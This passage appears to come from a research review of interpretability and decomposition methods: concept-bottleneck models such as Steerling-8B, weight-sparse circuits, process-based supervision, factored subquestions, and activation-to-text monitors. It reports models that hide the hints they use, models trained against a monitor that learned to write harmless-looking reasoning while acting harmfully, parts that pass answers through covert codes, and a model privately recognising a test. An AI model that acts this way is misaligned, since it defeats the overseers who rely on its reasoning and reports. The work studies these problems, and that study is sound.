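| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Most of the predictions are close, which is remarkable for such a large extrapolation from small models, but the independence loss is an exception. Madsen and colleagues highlight that Steerling did better than the first method's prediction of 2.16. However, the second method fits the small models much better, explaining 94% of the variation in this metric instead of 75%, and Steerling's loss is more than twice what that method predicts.

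Part of the improvement with size may come from larger hidden states, which can keep concepts further apart even if the training pressure to mix them is just as strong. The smallest models have hidden states of 320 numbers, which leaves little room for 33,732 distinct concept vectors, while Steerling's have 4,096. In the fitted curves, concept loss and independence depend mainly on the number of parameters, which is consistent with this explanation.

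How well the concept vectors match their names depends mainly on the amount of training text. In the small models, the match improved with more text, which counts against the idea that more training always makes the parts less faithful.

Steerling's own main run gave less favorable results. Alignment rose to nearly 4 in the first third and then slipped to 3.73. The independence loss stayed low for most of the run and rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to two schedules that had advanced together. One had the model fill in texts with most of their words masked, and the other made it rely more and more on its own concept predictions instead of the labels. Changes in the second stage brought the loss down, but training on instructions raised it to 2.863, its highest value of the three stages.

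To prevent leakage, the designers replace the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones, always early in training, as in independent training, and half the time later. The replacement also forces each concept's vector to promote words that suit the concept. When they phased it out in an experiment with a small model, alignment stalled at about 2.6, compared with 3.7 when they kept replacing concepts half the time, while performance on language tasks was the same. This is direct evidence of optimization pressure, since the model predicted text equally well with vectors that matched their names less well.

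Steerling's second stage also phased out the replacement, and alignment did not fall. Vectors that have settled may be more stable than those still forming. But the learning rate was also falling to zero, so training could change the vectors less and less.

### Steering through the concepts

If the model's decisions depend on the concepts, changing the concepts should change what it writes. Guide Labs presents this control as the main practical benefit. Its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes finding the concepts behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppressing them while the model runs.

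One way to suppress a concept is to subtract its contribution from every word's logit, but this also raises the logits of words that the concept had lowered. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept about publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract the contribution only from words that the concept promotes, and also push the hidden state away from the concept in the transformer's layers.

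To strengthen a concept, they add its vector to the hidden state in those layers. After the main training run, this often failed, and for roughly a third of the concepts the activation stayed near zero however much of the vector they added. A model can thus have an exact sum over concepts and still not respond when one is strengthened, because an intervention earlier in the network has to pass through layers that were not trained with interventions.

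They fixed this by training the model to activate an added concept and to produce words typical of it. An AI judge then rated how clearly the texts expressed the chosen concept and how well they read, each on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after the main run | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, after the main run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
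| Steering, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expresses concepts more strongly than prompting does but produces clumsier text, and the combined scores are almost equal. Because the model has learned to respond to these interventions, its response is weak evidence about which concepts it relies on without them. Removing the residual is a better test. Guide Labs reports that doing so in the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the known and unknown concepts together provide most of the information needed for those tasks.

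An outside test produced a much worse result. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling to spot medical emergencies in short case descriptions, then changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of emergency. On physician-written cases, the best of their main settings corrected 17 of 85 missed emergencies but turned 25 of 47 correct detections into misses. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and caused 29 new misses, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

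They explain the failure by pointing out that 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01, and conclude that the concepts contribute almost nothing. That doesn't follow, because the model uses at most 32 of its 33,732 known concepts at a time, so at least 99.9% of the activations should be near zero by design.

The model could also barely do the task it was tested on. Before any steering, Steerling flagged 35% of the emergencies and 30% of the harmless cases, so it hardly distinguished between them. Basu and colleagues apparently used the base model, which has no training in following instructions. Their best setting reduced the chosen concepts to zero, where most already were, and a change that small should not reverse half of the correct answers. The model's original answers involved random sampling, so many of the reversals were probably due to chance. Edits to the concepts may work better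 on a task the model can do, but this experiment gives no reason to rely on them for correcting mistakes.

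## What AI safety proposals assume about decomposed systems

Several AI safety proposals would have people oversee a system by checking each of its parts, because this looks easier than checking everything the system might do. The parts range from single connections in a network to questions and answers in plain English. Most of these systems don't add up their parts, so a part has no contribution in the strict sense. But isolation, leakage and identifiability still determine what an overseer can learn by inspecting a part.

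### Interpretable models in place of written reasoning

Language models often write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that this text is not enough to explain the answer. In one experiment they cite, researchers put an answer into the question as a hint. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with features that work like a lookup table, but its explanation described adding digit by digit. Barez and colleagues also used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and about 22% had methods or safety arguments that depend on the text being faithful.

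They mainly recommend better testing. They also suggest developing models whose internal computations people can follow, and cite Rudin's argument for using such models in high-stakes decisions. An overseer could then trace a written step to the parts of the network that produced it.

The design would determine what separates the parts and what training rewards, but this use needs all three conditions. Suppose a question contains the hint "32" and the model writes out a sum that comes to 32. If the part labelled "addition" can read the hint directly, or if its value also encodes the hint, the overseer will see an active addition part and accept a calculation that the model never relied on. And if the data allow the score to be divided in two ways, one crediting addition and the other crediting the hint, the overseer's verdict depends on which one training happened to reach.

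Barez and colleagues acknowledge that an interpretable model doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning, although it should make spurious steps easier to find. They also expect such a model to be less capable, and say that making up the loss with a much larger model is currently impractical. Their evidence for this drawback comes from transformers with very few connections. The drawback is far smaller for a concept layer like the one in Steerling-8B, but the transformer beneath that layer remains opaque.

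### Weight-sparse transformers

A transformer's layers read from a running vector and add their results to it. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every entry of that vector. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code at OpenAI with most of these connections removed. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

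The parts are neurons and other single values inside the network, joined by the surviving weights. The network is trained only to predict the next token, and no term in the loss assigns meanings to the parts. But the limit on connections is fixed, so training can't exceed it to improve accuracy, as it could if extra connections were only penalized.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could do the task with every other part frozen at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

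The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that is active on any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05, so the model should fail on long nested lists. The full model did fail on them, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the circuit's small size, because the circuit was used to predict a mistake of the full model on a kind of input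 that wasn't used to find the circuit.

### Whether the model uses the circuit

Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved performance on its task, and freezing the circuit itself severely damaged it. Gao and colleagues still caution that these tests are an imperfect measure of faithfulness. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) replicates their main results and presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's real computation. One plausible reason is that searching for a circuit is itself a form of training. The search adjusts which parts stay on to lower the task's loss, so it can find a combination that works once the rest is frozen, even if the full model does the task another way.

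Redundancy also complicates the test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. In 14 cases, the circuit alone gave the expected word at least 95% of its original probability. But in 5 cases, the model without the circuit kept more than a fifth of that probability, and for some prompts it kept much of it. Other parts of the model evidently supported the same word. Identifiability would therefore matter most to an overseer who used a circuit to show why a model did something.

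Weight sparsity doesn't isolate parts, since attention can still bring a part information from anywhere in the text. It also doesn't prevent leakage. Gao and colleagues found that some parts carry information in the exact size of their activation as well as in whether they are on, and soft concept scores leak in the same way.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short description can capture when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. A language model writes a rule, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". The researchers then switch the weight off wherever the rule doesn't hold and, in a separate run, wherever it does. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If keeping it only where the rule holds reduces that increase to 0.002, the rule recovers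 80% of the effect. If keeping it only elsewhere reduces the increase to 0.009, that recovers 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of 80% and 100% − 10%, which is 80%. A rule passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text.

| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rules | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
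| A second sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| A dense model with the second model's architecture | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparsity helps, but about 85% of the surviving weights in the best model have no reliable description. The test detects when a weight also matters outside its described context, which a plain removal test can miss. It can't detect a second function in the same context, because the rule describes when a weight matters, not what it does.

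### A thousandfold cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to train interpretable frontier models this way. One of the researchers writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a downside they accept because it makes the circuits so clean. Barez and colleagues cite the method as a step towards interpretable replacements for today's models, but its designers see it mainly as a way to study them.

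Gao and colleagues propose two uses for sparse models. The first is to build a series of them, up to about the ability of GPT-3, that could reveal patterns to look for in larger models. The second is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps called bridges that translate between their internal values. In a first test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change over the bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest training such pairs on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal.

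A bridge makes identifiability more important, because the overseer reads one model to learn about another. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows the danger in a related tool, a second model that researchers train to re-express a network's computation in simpler features. In a toy problem with a known answer, the second model replaced multi-step computations with sums of single steps. Suppose a network first computes u = "a and b" and then y = "u and c". A single step that outputs yes when a + b + c = 3 gives the same answer on all eight possible inputs, but it never computes u, so nobody can change u in it to see what happens when u is wrong.

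Training constrains bridged models more tightly, because it also rewards them for matching the dense model's internal values at each layer and for working when researchers swap values between the two models. This should rule out many false matches, but the sparse model can still compute the same values at each layer in a different way than the dense model does.

### Rewarding the steps instead of the result

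The parts can also be steps in a task. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from the applied machine learning lab Ought, distinguishes systems by what their builders supervise. Ought calls a system process-based if people can understand how it divides up a task and supervise the steps directly. In an outcome-based system, training rewards only the final result.

A process-based system asked whether iron supplements help, for instance, would search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial, discard those with a high risk of bias and summarise the rest. Its builders would train a separate network for each step, using human demonstrations or feedback for that step alone. The essay compares this with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and plan, even though they had not launched similar telescopes. Ought built its research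 assistant, Elicit, on this principle.

MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, is the essay's example of parts that only look meaningful. One network represents the situation, another predicts how moves change it, and a third evaluates positions and chooses moves. Training optimises all three together for reward and for consistency with one another, so none of them has to represent the game in a way that people could interpret, even though the second looks like a model of the game.

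Ought expects pressure to train all the steps of any well-divided system together, because this can almost always improve a given measure of success. Ought says such training "messes with the meaning of the components". The essay offers no experiment, but fine-tuning with open attention had this effect on components representing bird parts, as did phasing out the labelled concepts in a small version of Steerling.

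Suppose one network selects passages from studies of iron supplements and another summarises them, and both learn only from ratings of the summary. The first network could signal the answer to the second through where in each study it quotes from, even though every passage would still look like a sensible quotation. A selector can do the same with a review by choosing between its first and last words. Training each network on its own task removes the reward for this signalling.

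Separate training also helps with identifiability, because a step with its own target can't swap roles with its neighbour. It is less reliable against leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft concept scores carry extra information even when nothing rewards it, and a paragraph can carry much more than a score. A step that outputs only "randomised trial: yes" is closer to a hard concept, so designers worried about leakage should prefer such steps to free text where the task allows.

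Supervising a model's steps also trains it to produce steps that the supervisor approves of. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment that rewarded models partly for how a monitor rated their written reasoning. The models learned to write reasoning that looked harmless while still acting harmfully. Ought would reply that people should judge whether a step does its job, but they can judge this only from what they can see.

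In vision and language, end-to-end training replaced earlier, more structured systems, and Ought concedes in the essay that structured systems do much worse on standard benchmarks. Ought hopes that process-based systems could preserve themselves by rejecting changes that make a step's role less clear, but admits that this works only if the distinction between clear and unclear roles is fairly sharp. In concept models it often isn't, since a concept score can be accurate and still leak information beyond the concept.

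### Subquestions in separate contexts

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a language model at Anthropic split questions into subquestions and answer each in a fresh context, without the original question or the other subquestions. This closely resembles running each part of a bird through the network alone.

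The method, factored decomposition, has three stages. For example, to find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first writes two subquestions about when the bands formed. It then answers them separately, with 1996 and 2004. Later subquestions can include earlier answers, and the model continues until it has enough information. In the last stage, it receives the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and chooses its final answer.

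Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version that writes subquestions and answers in a single context. They used 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that change after a planted mistake | Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, only worked examples | 79.7% | – | −16.6 points |
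| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | −21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | −29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | −9.2 points |

The reasoning never mentioned the user's suggestion, so a drop in the last column shows its unstated influence. Writing subquestions in one context made the model more susceptible to the suggestion than an ordinary chain of thought did, while separating the contexts cut the drop by about two-thirds. The protection therefore comes from restricting the information available for each answer, not from the subquestion format. Late and early masking of bird parts differed in the same way.

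A different bias, making "A" the right answer in every worked example, had little effect on any method in which the model wrote out its reasoning. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with a chain of thought and by 2.8 points when the model answered subquestions in one context. It rose by 2.1 points when the model answered them in separate contexts, probably by chance.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also cut the reasoning short to measure how much of it the model needed to reach its usual answer. A higher score means the answer depended more on the full reasoning. Answering subquestions in separate contexts scored 20.5, compared with 11.7 for answering them in one context and 10.8 for a chain of thought.

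The results for planted mistakes are harder to interpret. Changing the founding date of The Shins from 1996 to 1998, for example, shouldn't change the answer, so even a perfectly faithful method would score below 100%. The model also rewrites all the steps after the mistake, and a less stable method will give different answers more often simply because it wrote something new. Still, instability alone can't easily explain the gap between 9.6% and 33.6%.

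Isolation holds only in the middle stage, where the subquestions are answered. The model that writes the subquestions receives the user's suggestion and can generate subquestions about whatever supports it, just as a selector with access to the whole image can choose a pixel that gives away the digit. The last stage also receives the suggestion and can discard any answers that contradict it. It can combine the answers in any way, so no fixed share of the result can be attributed to any one answer. People can still check each answer separately, for example by looking up the year a band formed.

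Chain-of-thought reasoning scored 6.3 points higher than answering without reasoning, but answering subquestions in separate contexts scored only 2.1 points higher. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that did not make sense by themselves, then repeated them without fixing the problem. Training might recover much of the loss, as it did for isolated bird parts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose such training, but their experiments used only prompting.

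Training would also create an incentive that prompting avoids. If the reward depends on the final answer, training favors subquestions that carry helpful information, such as "In what year before 2004 did The Shins form?" The answering context is still separate, but it now contains the other band's date. A fixed pixel boundary can't leak this way because the model doesn't write messages across it. Rewarding each stage for its own task would reduce the incentive, which is why the method fits well with Ought's proposal.

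Later evidence on written reasoning is mixed. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, mentioned a hint in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. But newer models can also do more without writing anything down, and a model that can answer the original question that way needs the subanswers less. The 2023 figures come from a relative of Claude 1.3, so they are a poor guide to how much a current model would depend on subanswers.

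### Translating activity into text

For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to break models down into understandable components and explain how they interact. In December 2026, the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it now gives priority to work that can help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch fewer safety issues. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning its internal activity into text works well enough for monitors that Anthropic already runs. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering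 a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model under study turns a vector of internal activity into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

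The description is a bottleneck made of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that training doesn't explicitly reward it for being faithful. The same is true of a concept bottleneck model with λ set to zero. The two copies could in principle learn a code that depends more on which words are used than on what they mean. But both copies start as ordinary language models, so words begin with their usual meanings, and the descriptions became more informative during training.

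Monitoring also requires less of the text than the other proposals require of their parts. An alarm that detects 60 of 100 harmful acts is useful, because investigators can check each case it flags by other means. But proving that a model had no harmful motive requires an account that leaves out nothing important, which a description with unknown gaps can't provide.

Two further results suggest that overseers may be able to use the parts of ordinary models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons of existing language models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers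 misread the classic evidence that neurons are hopelessly mixed. The last layer of a well-known image classifier had seemed almost uninterpretable, but ordinary improvements to the architecture made at least 99% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

If Cammarata is right, there is less reason to use sparse training. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested single weights, so their very low scores for dense models don't refute the idea. A neuron can have a clear role even if it depends on thousands of connections, none of which matters much alone. But a neuron with a clear role isn't isolated, and people can easily name it without capturing everything it does.

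### What carries over from birds and house prices

Some of the earlier results are mathematical and also apply to language. A computation can be divided in two different ways that produce the same outputs, whether the parts are columns in a table or steps in a circuit. Rewarding the final result also favours any simple code that parts trained together can use to pass information to each other. Such codes may form more easily in language than in images, because the answer to a yes-or-no question takes only one bit, and a paragraph has far more places to encode it than a single pixel.

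The measured effects of isolation don't predict how much it would hurt the performance of a system that writes software for a day, where a step may depend on hundreds of earlier decisions. Isolating object parts lowered accuracy by at most about three points in image classifiers trained under isolation. Using separate contexts lowered scores by 4.2 points compared with a chain of thought, on different tasks and without training.

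Removing a part is also much simpler in an image, where a researcher can compare several ways of covering a wing. Deleting a step from a chain of thought leaves text that the model would probably never have written. As Barez and colleagues point out, a changed answer may reflect that strange text rather than the importance of the missing step. Freezing parts of a circuit at their average values raises a similar problem, because those parts may never all be at their averages at the same time in normal use.

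Another difference is whether labels are available. Parisini and colleagues could measure leakage because they knew the true value of every concept. Leakage from the steps of a literature review can be measured in much the same way, because people can still establish the true answer to "Was this a randomised trial?" But there is no independent record of what a neuron that someone has named "list depth" should contain, and there are no past labelled cases for a subquestion that the model invents for one user.

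The evidence on selectors probably applies to language more directly than the evidence on BagNets or additive models, because a BagNet's patches lie on a fixed grid, while a language model chooses its own subquestions after reading everything. Experimenters could measure how much that choice matters by fixing the subquestions and answers from a neutral prompt, adding the user's suggestion only in the last stage, and comparing the drop in accuracy with the full 9.2-point drop. The difference between the two drops would come mostly from the choice of subquestions.

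If two columns in a house-price dataset have identical values, fitting an additive model can't determine which one affects the price. This identifiability problem is more serious for safety than for prices. If graders checked every task in a model's training, "the user asked for this" and "a grader will check this" would be true in exactly the same cases, and a part named "follows the user's request" might respond to either. More training data of the same kind wouldn't show which. Telling them apart requires tasks that users request but nobody grades.
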